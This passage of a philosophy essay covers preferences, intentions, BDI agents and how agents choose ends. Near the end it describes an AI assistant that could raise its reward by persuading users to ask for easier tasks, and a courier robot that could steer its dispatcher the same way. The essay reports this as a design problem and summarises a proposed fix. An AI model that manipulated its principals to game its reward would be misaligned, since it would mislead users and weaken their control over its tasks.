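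This brings the model closer to everyday explanation. The everyday desire is now for a property, such as calm, and the preference between whole outcomes follows from that desire. But this also means that ordinary decision theory, which starts with the preference, leaves out the step that most interested the coffee drinker's flatmate. A defender of the choice-pattern view could also use the properties only to organise the coffee drinker's choices, and the equation doesn't show whether she weighs anything in her head.

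### Does functionalism collapse into behaviour?

Christopher Clarke, who treats preferences as shorthand for choices, objects that functionalist hypotheses about preferences reduce to claims about input and output. Suppose a functionalist economist says that the coffee drinker is in some state which, given what she believes about her options, leads her to choose coffee. Apart from the mention of a state, this is a claim about what she chooses in which circumstances. Mentioning the state seems to add almost nothing, since something inside her must produce her choices.

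One reply is to describe a role for desires that goes beyond producing choices. A desire for calm may lead the coffee drinker to choose tea, but it also affects what she notices and plans, and it interacts with her other desires. Hilary Putnam's early functionalism identified mental states with the states of an abstract computing machine. Two such machines can give the same output for every input while passing through different states. For example, one courier robot might plan its route while another looks up each turn. Describing a machine's states therefore requires more than describing its inputs and outputs.

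Another reply uses Dietrich and List's weaker premise that playing the role of a preference is only evidence of a mental state. On that premise, the hypothesis is about the state itself, much as a diagnosis of malaria is about a parasite and not just a fever. Psychologists could then discover more about the state than its effects on choice.

Both replies work, but they make the account less general. Economic theory doesn't describe the inner role of a preference in any detail, so functionalists have to take the description from folk psychology or psychological research. The more they take, the fewer agents their account will cover. Clarke's objection seems correct for a functionalism that defines preferences only by their effects on choice, which is also the version that best preserves the generality economists want.

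### Language agents

The architecture of some AI systems fits folk psychology unusually closely. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss language agents, which combine a language model with files that record observations, plans and goals in plain English. Their main example is a group of agents that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built in 2023 to live in a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent stores its observations in a memory file and uses the model to score their importance. The model then draws general conclusions from the memories and writes a plan for the day, which the agent can revise as events unfold.

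One agent's initial description gave it the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent met every resident of the town, invited them, asked what activities they would like, and worked their answers into its plans. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that the sentences in its file are its beliefs and desires, and test this claim against the main philosophical theories.

| Theory | What beliefs and desires require | Do language agents have them? |
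|---|---|---|
| Narrow dispositionalism | Dispositions to act and reason in the right ways | Yes |
| Interpretationism (Davidson, Dennett) | Behaviour that makes sense as rational | Yes |
| Representationalism (Jerry Fodor) | Inner representations with meaning and the right effects | Yes |
| Lewis's functionalism | States that fit the platitudes of folk psychology | Yes |
| Psychofunctionalism | States with the roles that research finds in human minds | Perhaps not |
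| Wide dispositionalism | Dispositions to conscious experience as well | Borderline at best, if they aren't conscious |

Interpretationists and representationalists can accept the conclusion without being functionalists. Whether functionalists can accept it depends on where their description of the functional role comes from. Smallville's designers built the agents around beliefs, goals and plans, so the agents fit Lewis's platitudes almost by construction. They may be a much worse fit for what psychologists discover about human brains.

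Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini take it as clear that English sentences have meanings, whatever produced them, but this is also open to challenge. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that literal meaning requires certain intentions, which language models can't plausibly have. If so, the sentences the model writes into the file have no meaning and can't be beliefs in Fodor's sense.

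Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini do exclude some cases. A marionette can behave in very complex ways but has no beliefs, because the puppeteer's thoughts about each movement explain that movement. They exclude characters in novels and companies such as Microsoft for the same reason. A critic could apply this test to the characters in Smallville, since a language model works out what each one should do next. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini can answer that the model is part of the agent. They compare it to the agent's cerebral cortex, and a person's cortex is not an outside puppeteer. This answer is reasonable, but it means the agent is the whole system and not just the character in the file.

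They are more doubtful about language models without such files, because these models may lack desires stable enough for agency. Goldstein and Levinstein address that question in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* by examining the models' internal representations and dispositions to act.

Smallville supports only half of Lewis's position. The party planner's file contains sentences about what it has seen and what it wants, but no credences or utilities. Its importance scores aren't utilities, because they rank memories rather than outcomes. If the planner has beliefs and desires, it has them whether or not its choices satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. So the case for describing a machine in folk-psychological terms isn't automatically a case for describing it as an expected utility maximiser.

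### Explanation as evidence of agency

In *Can AI systems have free will?*, Christian List applies to machines the approach that he and Dietrich took to economics. He defines an intentional agent as something that can act in a goal-directed way on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires. Dennett holds that agency consists in being well explained in these terms, whereas List treats a good explanation of this kind only as evidence of agency, just as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive.

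For List, the agential explanation must be clearly better than the alternatives. The simplest kind of chess computer chooses the move that scores highest on some function, so one could describe it equally well as an agent with a goal or as a mechanism that takes each board position to the next. List thinks it would be a mistake to see more than a mechanism in this computer or in a thermostat. But if an AI system is too complex to explain in practice without attributing beliefs and goals to it, he thinks the case for calling it an agent is much like the case for calling people agents.

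The argument again relies on functional roles when it is applied to language models. Critics say that the models only reproduce statistical patterns, and point out that they may answer the same question differently when a user rephrases it. List replies that a system trained only to reduce its prediction errors could still develop states that function as beliefs, because an accurate picture of the world helps with many tasks. He cites work by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who found neurons in language models that reliably encode positions in space and time. These neurons are evidence that the models represent space and time. Calling such states beliefs also requires accepting that functioning as a belief is enough to be one, or at least good evidence of being one, even if the system has no conscious experience.

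List also says that a mental state controls an action when the agent would act in similar circumstances with the state but wouldn't act without it. An engineer could check this in Smallville by deleting the sentence about the party from the planner's file, or copying it into another agent's file, and seeing who sends invitations. If the agents sent invitations only when their files contained the sentence, it would be a cause of the behaviour, which a pattern in choices can't be. A functionalist would then have good reason to call the sentence a desire, though Hausman could still ask whether the agent had judged that holding the party was best.

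## The view that intentions are a third kind of state

The agents in Smallville store observations and goals, and they also write plans. Lewis's platitudes concern belief, desire, preference and choice, and a plan is not obviously any of these. Michael Bratman argues that plans consist of intentions, and that intentions do not reduce to desires and beliefs. He developed this planning theory in papers from the early 1980s onwards and in his 1987 book *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*.

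### What an intention does

In lecture slides, Wooldridge, Parsons and colleagues (2017) quote a 1990 passage in which Bratman calls his desire to play basketball "merely a potential influencer of my conduct". Once he intends to play, Bratman says, he normally stops weighing the pros and cons.

Deciding to do something raises the question of how to do it. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) gives the example of a woman who decides to read a certain book today. She has no copy, so she must work out whether to borrow or buy one. Neither wanting to read the book nor believing that she will read it would be enough to raise this problem for her. People can want to read a book for years without looking for a copy, and someone who believes that they will oversleep tomorrow doesn't start working out how to do it.

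The intention also excludes some options before she compares them with others. If she plans to buy the book with cash, she can't also plan to spend all her cash at lunch. She still can if she has decided to buy the book but not how to pay, because she could use a card for the book. Plans are usually partial, and she can fill in the details later without reconsidering her decision to read the book.

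Bratman requires that an agent's intentions fit together into a plan that the agent could carry out in full if its beliefs were true. Desiring and trying don't have to meet this condition. He imagines someone playing two video games at once, one with each hand, where each target is hard to hit and the player knows that the games are set up so that hitting both is impossible. Aiming at both is still sensible, because it raises the chance of hitting one. A player who hits the first target by skill hits it intentionally. But the player can't have intended to hit it, since by symmetry they would also have intended to hit the other, knowing that they couldn't hit both.

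Philosophers disagree about how to describe such cases. In a review of Richard Holton's 2009 book on intention, *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, Ginet discusses someone who pushes one of a pair of doors while pulling the other, knowing that they open only one way. Holton would say that she has two partial intentions, which need not be consistent. Ginet thinks she has one ordinary intention, to open the doors by one action or the other. Ginet's description is simpler and preserves Bratman's consistency requirement.

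### Equally good options

When the courier robot's credence that the bridge is open is exactly two thirds, its expected travel time is 30 minutes by either route, so an expected utility calculation permits either. Suppose the robot has to choose tonight for a trip tomorrow, and a second robot will meet it on the way with another parcel. Either route will do, as long as both robots know which one the courier will take. Once the courier settles on the ring road, it can tell the second robot and look for a meeting place, although its utilities and its credence about the bridge have not changed. Bratman uses choices between equally attractive options to argue that settling on a plan is more than having a stronger desire.

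Someone who thinks that intentions reduce to desires and beliefs can reply that one belief has changed, because the courier now expects to take the ring road. But the courier had no evidence that it would take that road until it chose to. The reply works better for choices made on the spot. A robot that sets off in one direction breaks the tie by moving, since turning back would take extra time. So the example mainly supports the view that agents have intentions when they choose well before they act. Holton thinks that people often choose without judging any option to be best, because they are indifferent, can't compare the options or don't have time to work out which is best.

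### Leaving a decision alone

Bratman and colleagues accept that an agent with unlimited computing power might be able to calculate the best option at every moment. Real agents take time to calculate, and the longer they take, the more likely the world is to change and make their assumptions false. Plans help by reducing the number of options an agent has to weigh, but only if the agent doesn't keep reconsidering them. An agent should therefore usually stick to its plans, even though it will sometimes miss a better option.

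Temptation makes this harder to justify. Holton defines a resolution as an intention to do something, together with a second intention not to abandon the first when an expected temptation comes. Suppose a man resolves on Monday to refuse a cigarette at Friday's party. On Friday he may come to think that one cigarette would be best. If he smokes it, he doesn't act against his judgement at the time. Holton still calls him weak-willed, because he has unreasonably revised a resolution meant to withstand that inclination.

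Holton argues that the man can rationally refuse to smoke, even if he would now judge it best to smoke, because he can rationally decline to reopen the question. Holton and Bratman both assess ordinary cases of declining to reconsider by asking which habits of reconsidering serve an agent well in the long run, and Holton applies the same test to resolutions. A habit of reconsidering only when one learns something new seems reasonable, and the man has learnt nothing new about cigarettes since Monday.

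Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle tests this answer. On Monday a billionaire offers a woman a huge reward for forming the intention to drink an unpleasant toxin on Wednesday. The billionaire will pay on Tuesday, whether or not she later drinks it. By Wednesday she has the money and every reason not to drink, but she has learnt nothing she didn't expect. Bratman thinks it would be irrational for her not to reconsider, and Holton's position is less clear. Ginet suggests a good way to distinguish her case from the smoker's. On Monday the smoker expects that any change of mind on Friday will be a mistake, so he can reasonably hope not to reconsider, whereas the woman expects that her change of mind on Wednesday will be correct.

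*Resolution and Resolve* (2023) raises the further question of why a second intention, or a desire to stick to the first, should survive a temptation that makes the reasons for giving in so vivid. Holton's account may therefore explain why resolve is rational but not how people manage it, which is partly a question for experiments on commitment.

A decision theorist could accept much of Holton's account by calculating the expected utility of habits instead of single acts. Bratman resists applying this approach to reflective people without restriction, but conjectures that it may suit AI researchers designing a planner with limited computing power. Expected utility would then justify the planner's habits, but the planner would still need intentions to have those habits.

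### Cohen and Levesque's definition

In 1990 Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque turned part of Bratman's theory into logic. Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment*, specify how committed an agent is by stating when it may drop a goal. Their central notion is a persistent goal. Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, write the definition as follows, where x is the agent and p is what it wants to bring about:

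(P-GOAL x p) ≡ (CHOOSE x (LATER p)) ∧ (BEL x ¬p) ∧ [BEFORE ((BEL x p) ∨ (BEL x □¬p)) ¬(CHOOSE x (LATER p))]

The symbol □ means "always from now on", so □¬p means that p will never hold. If p is "the parcel is at the customer's door", the three clauses apply to the courier like this:

| Clause | Meaning | The courier |
|---|---|---|
| CHOOSE x (LATER p) | The agent wants p to hold later | It wants the parcel to be at the door later |
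| BEL x ¬p | The agent believes that p does not hold now | It believes the parcel isn't there yet |
| BEFORE … | Before the agent stops wanting p, it must come to believe that p holds or that p never will | It keeps the goal until it believes that it has delivered the parcel or never can |

The last clause adds commitment, which a desire lacks. The clause refers to the agent's beliefs, so a courier that wrongly believes it has delivered the parcel may drop the goal. But if the customer cancels the order, the courier must keep trying, because delivery is still possible. Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, call such an agent "fanatically" committed and add an escape condition, q, which is the agent's reason for keeping the goal. If q is "the customer still wants the parcel", the courier can give up once it believes that q is false.

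An intention to act is then a persistent goal to have done the action, believing immediately beforehand that one was about to do it. The belief condition excludes actions the agent does by accident.

The definition has some odd consequences, which Creel and colleagues take from a 1992 critique by Munindar Singh. An agent can't intentionally do the same thing twice in a row, because a persistent goal requires the agent to believe it has not just done that thing. A lumberjack's second chop could therefore never be intentional. Creel and colleagues solve this by tying each intention to an outcome, so that the lumberjack intends a deeper cut each time. Singh also showed that, under Cohen and Levesque's assumptions, an agent's goal can be guaranteed to come about even if the agent does nothing. To prevent this, Creel and colleagues add an assumption that agents don't put off acting forever.

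Cohen and Levesque build intentions out of beliefs and goals, so in one sense their theory is itself a reduction. But an intention in their theory is a pattern of beliefs and goals over time, which is more than a desire and a belief held at one moment. Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, go further and treat intention as a basic notion alongside belief and desire. Bratman's description of what intentions do is compatible with either approach.

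### One cycle of a belief–desire–intention program

Programmers have also built the theory into software. A belief–desire–intention program stores the three kinds of state separately. It usually also has a library of plans, which are recipes the agent knows but may not have adopted. In the design by Bratman, Israel and Pollack, the courier could start a cycle having already adopted a plan to deliver a parcel by the ring road, but not having chosen an exit.

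1. The courier updates its beliefs. Traffic on the ring road is light, and a customer across town has just asked for a collection.
2. One component looks for ways to complete the existing plan, and proposes exits 4 and 5. Another looks for opportunities in the new information, and proposes the collection.
3. A filter compares these options with the plan. Both exits are compatible with it, but the collection would prevent the delivery, so it fails.
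4. An override mechanism checks whether the collection is important enough to consider anyway. The designer might have made an exception for urgent medicine. If the collection is for medicine, the courier reconsiders the delivery. If it is for shoes, the courier never compares the two jobs.
5. The courier weighs the remaining options, chooses exit 4, adds it to the plan and drives on.

The courier could use expected utility in the last step. Its intentions would then determine which options enter the calculation, and the calculation would determine which new intention it forms. An ordinary decision model leaves out this division of labour because it starts with a complete list of options.

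Filtering may make the courier ignore the shoe customer even if the customer offered enough money that the courier would have changed its plan after thinking about it. If the override is too sensitive, however, the courier reconsiders at every piece of news and its plan saves it no effort. The right sensitivity depends on how quickly the courier's surroundings change and how long it takes to deliberate. The design also takes the courier's desires as given, so it leaves out deliberation about what to want.

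### Davidson's reduction

Donald Davidson at first thought that agents did not need a third kind of state. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held in 1963 that the phrase "the intention with which" someone acts redescribes the action in terms of a favourable attitude and a belief, and does not refer to any state. On this view, to say that a woman went to the kitchen with the intention of making coffee is to say that she went because she wanted coffee and believed she could make it there.

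This is a simple account of what people are doing now. It has more trouble explaining the reviewer who intends to review a book but hasn't opened it, because there is no action to redescribe. Davidson later changed his mind, and Luca Ferrero's *Intention* dates the change to a 1978 paper on intentions for the future. Philosophers of action now widely reject the reduction, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it is still fairly common in ethics and the philosophy of mind. Bratman describes his case in *Two Faces of Intention* as indirect, because it shows how well a theory works when it treats intentions as distinct but doesn't prove that no combination of desires and beliefs could play the same role.

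### From intentions to policies

A more recent argument for reduction comes from computer science. Simari and Parsons (2006), in *On the relationship between MDPs and the BDI architecture*, show how to translate between belief–desire–intention programs and Markov decision processes. They give both models the same states, actions and effects of actions. The program's beliefs, like the MDP's probability distribution, identify the agent's current state. Simari and Parsons set aside rewards and desires because they see these only as steps towards policies and intentions. They then have to relate a policy, which gives an action for every state, to a plan, which is a sequence of actions leading to an intended state.

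To get a plan from a policy, one starts at the agent's current state and follows the policy, assuming that each action has its most likely result, until no neighbouring state is more valuable. That state becomes the intention, and the path to it becomes the plan. In the other direction, the i-th action of a plan ψ receives the value

i · U(ψ)

where U(ψ) is the utility of the plan. If the courier's plan has three steps and a utility of 1, the steps get the values 1, 2 and 3, and everything else gets 0. A standard algorithm then spreads these values to the other states, so that a courier that has strayed from its path also has an action to take.

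Simari and Parsons prove that if the program always picks the best intention and the best plan for it, its plans agree with the optimal policy. The result also holds when the outcomes of actions are uncertain, and even when the agent doesn't know its current state, if one treats each probability distribution over states as a state. But a program normally picks an intention before it has worked out how much effort success would take or how likely it is, so it can't be sure of picking the best one. In Simari and Parsons's *Markov Decision Processes and the Belief-Desire-Intention Model*, the MDP approach consistently did better in small versions of Tileworld, a simulated grid in which an agent has to reach holes. It lost this advantage in versions too large to solve exactly.

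The translation preserves what the agent does along its plan but loses some of the agent's reasons for doing it. The values 1, 2 and 3 rise along the courier's path only to keep it on that path. Reading them as the courier's utilities would imply that it likes some junctions more than others, when it only wants to deliver a parcel.

The resulting policy is also a "snapshot", as Simari and Parsons put it, and may stop being valid when the agent changes its intention. They can avoid this by working out which intention the program would adopt in every state, but that takes at least as much computation as solving the MDP directly. The agent then loses the saving in computation that was Bratman's main reason for giving a limited agent intentions.

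Their proof also assumes that both models break ties in the same way, which sets aside the case of equally good options. Suppose the bridge and the ring road are equally good routes, and the courier chose one last night but hasn't told anyone. This morning it is at the same depot with the same parcel and the same credence about the bridge, whichever route it chose. A policy that assigns one action to each combination of these can't make the courier take whichever route it chose. A modeller can fix this by making the policy depend on the courier's whole history, or by adding last night's choice to its state. Either change works, but the second gives the model a separate record of what the courier has settled on, which is what Bratman means by an intention.

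## The view that choosing ends is part of agency

Some philosophers and psychologists argue that rational choice models can't describe how people choose their ends, because the models take those ends as given. People take up careers, hobbies and causes, and sometimes drop them after concluding that they weren't worth the trouble. The courier in Bratman, Israel and Pollack's design chooses its route and ignores most new jobs, but somebody else decided that it should deliver parcels.

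Philosophers call the opposing view instrumentalism. Fehige (2001), in *Instrumentalism*, defines it as the doctrine that a choice of means can be more or less rational but an end can't. Bertrand Russell put it more bluntly in 1954, writing that reason "has nothing whatever to do with the choice of ends" (quoted in Schmidtz 2008, *Choosing Ends*).

How much instrumentalism excludes depends on what counts as an end. Fehige holds, roughly, that a person desires something if thinking of it fully and vividly would please her. A drug could make her enthusiastic about anything, so Fehige suggests asking how she would feel when calm, sober and awake. By this test, anything she is enthusiastic about only because of the drug isn't one of her ends, so an instrumentalist can dismiss it without calling any end irrational. Instrumentalists can therefore accept much of the criticism people make of one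 another's wants, but not that a person could reason her way to a new end that serves nothing she already wants.

### Acting on someone else's goal

The economist Amartya Sen divides self-interest into three assumptions, though economists often treat it as one. Davis (2004) sets out the three in *Identity and Commitment*.

| Assumption | What it requires | Someone who breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-centred welfare | A person's welfare depends only on her own consumption and the richness of her own life | A woman whose friend's bad news makes her miserable |
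| Self-welfare goal | Her only goal is to maximise her own welfare | A campaigner who wears herself out for prisoners she will never meet |
| Self-goal choice | She bases every choice entirely on pursuing her own goals | Perhaps a library reader who moves to a worse desk so that a stranger can spread out his maps |

The assumptions are independent. The miserable friend may still care only about her own welfare, if she helps in order to feel better. The campaigner may still be pursuing only her own goals, since justice for the prisoners is one of them. Neither case is a problem for expected utility theory, because the theory doesn't require ends to be selfish.

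Sen's more radical claim is that people can rationally break the last assumption. In *Why Exactly Is Commitment Important for Rationality?* (2005), he argues that someone who lives in a society has reasons to consider other people's goals, and can follow rules that go beyond pursuing her own goals, even if her own goals are unselfish. He calls this commitment. (Cohen and Levesque use the same word for something else, the persistence of a goal.)

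Philip Pettit replied in 2005 that an agent who acts on another person's goal has made that goal its own. The library reader moves so that the stranger will have space for his maps. Because that outcome guides what she does, she would stop packing up her books if he left. Giving him space is therefore her goal, however little she gains from it. Pettit accepts that commitment can modify a person's goals but finds it hard to see how it could displace them.

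Peter and Schmid (2005), in *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment*, grant that Sen's claim looks nonsensical for this reason, but defend it by arguing that the objection applies only to individual goals. If two people carry a table upstairs, the goal belongs to both jointly, and neither has adopted the other's. This is plausible for joint action, but the reader and the stranger aren't doing anything together. Even the table carriers each need a goal of their own, such as keeping their end level, to explain their individual movements.

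Pettit seems right that the reader has made the stranger's goal her own. But his reply also draws attention to her adopting it, since a minute earlier she had no goal concerning the stranger's maps. A utility function that ranks the stranger having space above her keeping a good desk describes her after she adopts the goal, but leaves out how she came to adopt it.

Sen also thinks that we can ask what we should want, as well as how to get what we do want, and Pettit's reply doesn't affect this point. Davis quotes Sen's description of a person as someone who can "examine one's values and objectives" and choose in the light of them.

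### How to reason about a final end

An end that serves another end is easy to assess. For example, someone who runs for her health should stop if running is ruining her knees. But a person pursues a final end for its own sake, so she can't assess it by asking whether it serves something else.

In his dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, the philosopher Henry Richardson starts from the fact that many final ends are vague. A person can want to be a good friend without having much idea what that involves, and she has to make the end more specific before she can act on it. Richardson asks how she can do this without being arbitrary. Drawing on Aristotle, he answers that she should choose the specification that best fits all her other ends.

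Suppose she also wants to be honest, and a friend asks what she thinks of his dull novel. Her two ends conflict if being a good friend means saying pleasant things, but not if it means helping him with what he cares about, because then she can tell him that the middle chapters drag. If she moves from the first idea of friendship to the second, she may still care about honesty and kindness as much as before, though an economist might describe the change as giving more weight to honesty and less to kindness.

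Fit is a rather conservative test, since a person's ends can fit together perfectly and all be trivial. It is also hard to build into a model. Garver's review of Richardson's 1994 book (both titled *Practical Reasoning About Final Ends*) quotes Richardson's remark that practical reasoning "cannot be usefully formalized as having a 'logic' of its own".

Elijah Millgram thinks people learn what matters from experience, by being disappointed or pleasantly surprised. In an interview, *Practical Rationality and Division of Labor*, he gives his own career as an example. He went into philosophy to solve problems that would stay solved, but came to believe that philosophers never produce such results. He also found it very rewarding to attempt solutions and to take apart other people's, so he stayed for a different end from his original one.

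Millgram calls this kind of reasoning practical induction. It goes from particular judgements about what was worth doing to a general one. Buckareff, in *Elijah Millgram, Practical Induction*, illustrates it with a drinker who concludes from many good pints of Guinness that Guinness is worth drinking. Buckareff then raises the objection that the drinker may have wanted an enjoyable beer all along and simply predicted that he will enjoy the next pint. Expected utility theory can account for both the prediction and the standing desire.

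Millgram accepts that many cases are like this, but he argues that the explanation requires a desire that matches whatever the agent happens to learn, and that in an unfamiliar activity there won't be one. A migrating bird can manage with a desire to fly south that is triggered when winter approaches. But people move between specialised occupations that didn't exist when their ancestors evolved, so natural selection can't have given them the goals that each one requires.

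Buckareff isn't sure this answers the objection. An instrumentalist could suppose that everyone has a very general desire for whatever they find satisfying. But what people find satisfying in a new field depends partly on the standards they pick up there. For example, someone who has just learnt the rules of chess is unlikely to enjoy a subtle endgame. The general desire may be real, but most of its content comes from the learning it was supposed to explain.

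### What a goal does to a decision problem

Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *A goal-centric outlook on learning*, suggest that how rewarding an activity is depends on the person's goal at the time. They use a story from Roald Dahl's *Matilda*, in which Bruce Bogtrotter enjoys a stolen piece of chocolate cake. When the headmistress makes him eat a whole cake in front of the school, he soon feels sick, but he finishes it with new energy after the other children start cheering.

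In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards which actions to take in which states. Modellers usually specify the states, actions and rewards in advance. Molinaro and Collins argue that all three depend on the agent's goal, and give the example of two skiers on the same slope.

| | Skier looking for a friend | Skier in a slalom race |
|---|---|---|
| State | Where people are standing | Where the next gate is |
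| Actions | Any quick way down to the friend | Turns that pass the gates in the right direction |
| Reward | Reaching the friend | Finishing in a short time |

In one of the experiments they review, people in a brain scanner imagined using various objects for one of two goals, anchoring a boat or starting a fire. Their choices and the responses in several areas of the cortex depended more on how useful an object was for the current goal than on which object it was.

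People also tend to choose the best of several items faster if the items are valuable to them, but when they are asked to choose the worst, valuable items tend to slow them down. The instruction shouldn't reverse the effect if the value of the items alone determined speed. Molinaro and Collins conclude that people compute how well an item serves their goal, which researchers had often confused with how much people value it.

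Molinaro and Collins report the direction of these effects but not their size. The experimenters assigned the goals, so the results concern how a goal affects people once they have it, not how they choose it. A rational choice theorist could accommodate the results by describing the outcomes in more detail, for instance as having a heavy object when one needs an anchor. But the results count against a model in which the environment sets the rewards and they stay the same whatever the agent's goal.

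Molinaro and Collins propose a hierarchy of decisions in which people select a goal much as they select an action, by comparing values. A student may decide to become a doctor because she expects a good salary, because a parent is a doctor, or because she is learning quickly about the human body. She may also just be trying out the idea. Studies of people choosing their own tasks fit parts of this account. People tend to return to tasks at which they have succeeded, choose harder ones as they improve, and favour goals that offer the most opportunity to learn.

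### A higher utility function

If people select goals by comparing values, a rational choice theorist can reply that goal-setting is simply one more choice. The theorist treats adopting a goal g as an act and introduces a higher utility function V, which scores the result of adopting g in each state S of the world. The agent adopts the goal with the highest value of

EV(g) = Σ p(S) · V(g, S)

Suppose a student gives a value of 10 to becoming a doctor, 7 to becoming a nurse and 2 to failing to qualify. She thinks she has a 50 per cent chance of qualifying as a doctor and a 90 per cent chance of qualifying as a nurse. The expected value of aiming at medicine is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6, and that of aiming at nursing is 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 2 = 6.5, so she should aim at nursing. If good exam results raise her chance of becoming a doctor above about 56 per cent, she should change her goal to medicine.

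This is a good model of how people choose and revise goals that serve something else. But it takes the 10, the 7 and the 2 as given. If she chose those values too, she must have used a still higher function, and the same question arises about that function.

The regress could stop at ends that people never chose and so don't need reasons for choosing. Schmidtz's examples are survival and the wish to be good at what one does. People can reject such an end if they find a reason to, but until then it gives them a fairly stable basis for judging other ends. Molinaro and Collins similarly trace the value of some goals to the body's set points for things like hunger. But they doubt that biology alone can explain the variety of things people find rewarding, since people spend scarce time on Sudoku and on finishing races, and evolution is too slow to have supplied each of these interests.

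Even if the regress ends there, the highest function doesn't necessarily produce every ranking below it. Schmidtz imagines a teenager, Kate, who badly wants to settle on a career but has no idea which. She decides to become a surgeon and comes to pursue surgery for its own sake. Schmidtz calls her earlier end of settling on a career "maieutic", after the Greek word for midwifery, because she achieves it by acquiring another end.

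If Kate had become a surgeon only for the prestige, she would lose her reason to continue when she stopped caring about prestige. But she chose surgery to settle on a career. She achieved that end by choosing, and her pursuit of surgery doesn't depend on still having it. Her reason for choosing surgery therefore differs from her reason for pursuing it now. A critic might say that she still pursues surgery as a means of having a career. Schmidtz agrees that some people do, but thinks that whether everyone does is an empirical question. He says that a person can value something without pursuing it. For example, he values his parked car but would pursue it only if the brake failed.

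The higher-utility reply has difficulty with Kate's case. Suppose several careers would have satisfied her teenage wish equally well. A model containing only V predicts that she would now switch from surgery to one of the others for a small bonus, if retraining took no time, effort or money. If she refuses, the modeller needs to add a preference that she acquired by taking up surgery. V can explain why she wanted to acquire some such preference, but not why she now prefers surgery.

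The regress might also have no first end because it is circular. Molinaro and Collins admit that their theory has this feature, since goals determine rewards and rewards affect how much people value goals. They think the circle may be real and could explain how specific interests develop, and how a drug that boosts reward makes a person increasingly likely to pursue the drug. This is not contradictory, because yesterday's goals can shape today's values, which then shape tomorrow's goals. Richardson's method has no first end either, because a person adjusts each of her ends to fit the others.

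But an agent like this doesn't maximise one fixed V over time. A theorist could still define a function over whole lives that takes account of every goal the agent acquires. On the choice-pattern view, this is enough if the function fits what the agent would choose. On the mental-state view, the function has to correspond to something in the agent, and neither Kate's story nor the experiments give much reason to think that people have a state that ranks whole lives. The reply is most convincing for an agent whose highest function someone has written down.

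### Machines that receive their ends

Someone can write down such a function for a machine. In their working paper *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025, updated July 2026), Chai and Railton observe that the people who operate AI systems still specify most of the systems' goals. A passenger tells a driverless car where to go, so the regress ends with the passenger. Likewise, an engineer gives a coding agent its task. The systems choose only sub-goals and plans. Whether training also gives them other goals is a separate, empirical question.

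Chai and Railton point out that nothing in the general idea of agency requires end goals to be fixed, because people and other animals form and modify them too. They suggest that they do this because it makes them more flexible. Wired-in behaviour takes little thought and works well in recurring circumstances, but it makes an agent slower to adapt when circumstances change.

They don't make choosing one's ends a condition of being an agent, though. They describe agency in terms of several capacities that come in degrees, one of which is having or acquiring goals. Even a sponge larva, which swims towards light and looks for a place to settle on a reef, has some agency in their sense. It seems better to say that the driverless car is an agent lacking a capacity most people have than to deny that it is an agent at all.

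Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object more directly to using rational choice models in AI. They repeat the familiar objection that expected utility theory doesn't cover where preferences should come from. They add that AI researchers use the word "reward" for what is desirable in itself, for a signal that helps a system learn, for the value of a step towards something else, and for a goal. They note that better tools exist for some of these, such as logical specifications for goals and partial plans for intentions.

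They propose modelling human decisions in three stages. A person first evaluates the options separately under each of her values, then weighs the values against one another where she can, and then decides. Someone thinking of emigrating might compare two countries for political freedom and for material security, and find that she can't say how much of one is worth how much of the other. This model explains where her preferences come from, but it takes her values as given, so it doesn't answer Sen's question of what she should value.

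Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also describe a problem for machines that bears on the higher-utility reply. Suppose an AI assistant's reward R depends on the current state s and on a context c, such as the user's latest instruction. The assistant's utility over a whole history is the sum

U = Σ R(sₜ, cₜ)

where t runs over the time steps. While an instruction is in force, the assistant tries to carry it out. But it can also increase the sum by getting into contexts that offer more reward, for example by persuading the user to ask for easier things.

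The courier robot would have the same incentive if it earned one point for each delivery. A trip across the river takes 30 minutes and a trip down the street takes 5, so in an hour it can earn 2 points or 12. If it could influence the dispatcher, it would earn more by getting itself sent down the street. An agent that chose its own goals by the same rule would choose easy ones. People's preference for goals that offer progress suggests that they don't generally do this. A higher utility function therefore has to score goals by whether they are worth achieving, rather than just count successes, and someone has to decide what makes a goal worth achieving.

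To remove the incentive, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues adapt an idea from the philosopher Elliott Thornley. The assistant would prefer one history to another only if the same instructions arrive at the same times in both. A courier built this way would do each job as well as it could, and would have no reliable tendency to steer the dispatcher towards short trips. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say it is still unclear how to build such preferences into large systems. If engineers succeed, the courier will be safer partly because its preferences give it no basis for choosing between jobs, so the dispatcher will have to decide which deliveries are worth making.

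## The view that goal-directedness depends on inner mechanisms

Some psychologists and philosophers hold that having a goal depends on how an agent produces its behaviour. On this view, a courier robot that plans its trips can have a goal, while one that looks up each turn in a table has none. Psychologists developed a test for this difference using rats. A rat that presses a lever for food may want the food and have learnt that pressing brings it, or it may just press out of habit when it sees the lever.

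### Spoiling the reward

The test is called outcome devaluation. *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior* (Perez and Dickinson, 2019) illustrates it with an experiment from *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (Adams and Dickinson, 1981). Hungry rats pressed a lever to earn one kind of pellet, sugar or grain, and got the other kind free. The experimenters then removed the lever and made the rats ill after they ate one kind, until they refused to eat it. When the lever was returned, rats that now refused the kind they had earned pressed it less than rats that refused the free kind.

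The rats received no food during the test. If pressing had still produced the spoiled pellets, they could have learnt during the test that pressing now led to something nasty. Without food, they could work this out only by combining what they had learnt about the lever with what they later learnt about the pellets. A habit links the lever directly to pressing, so a rat acting from habit should press as much as before.

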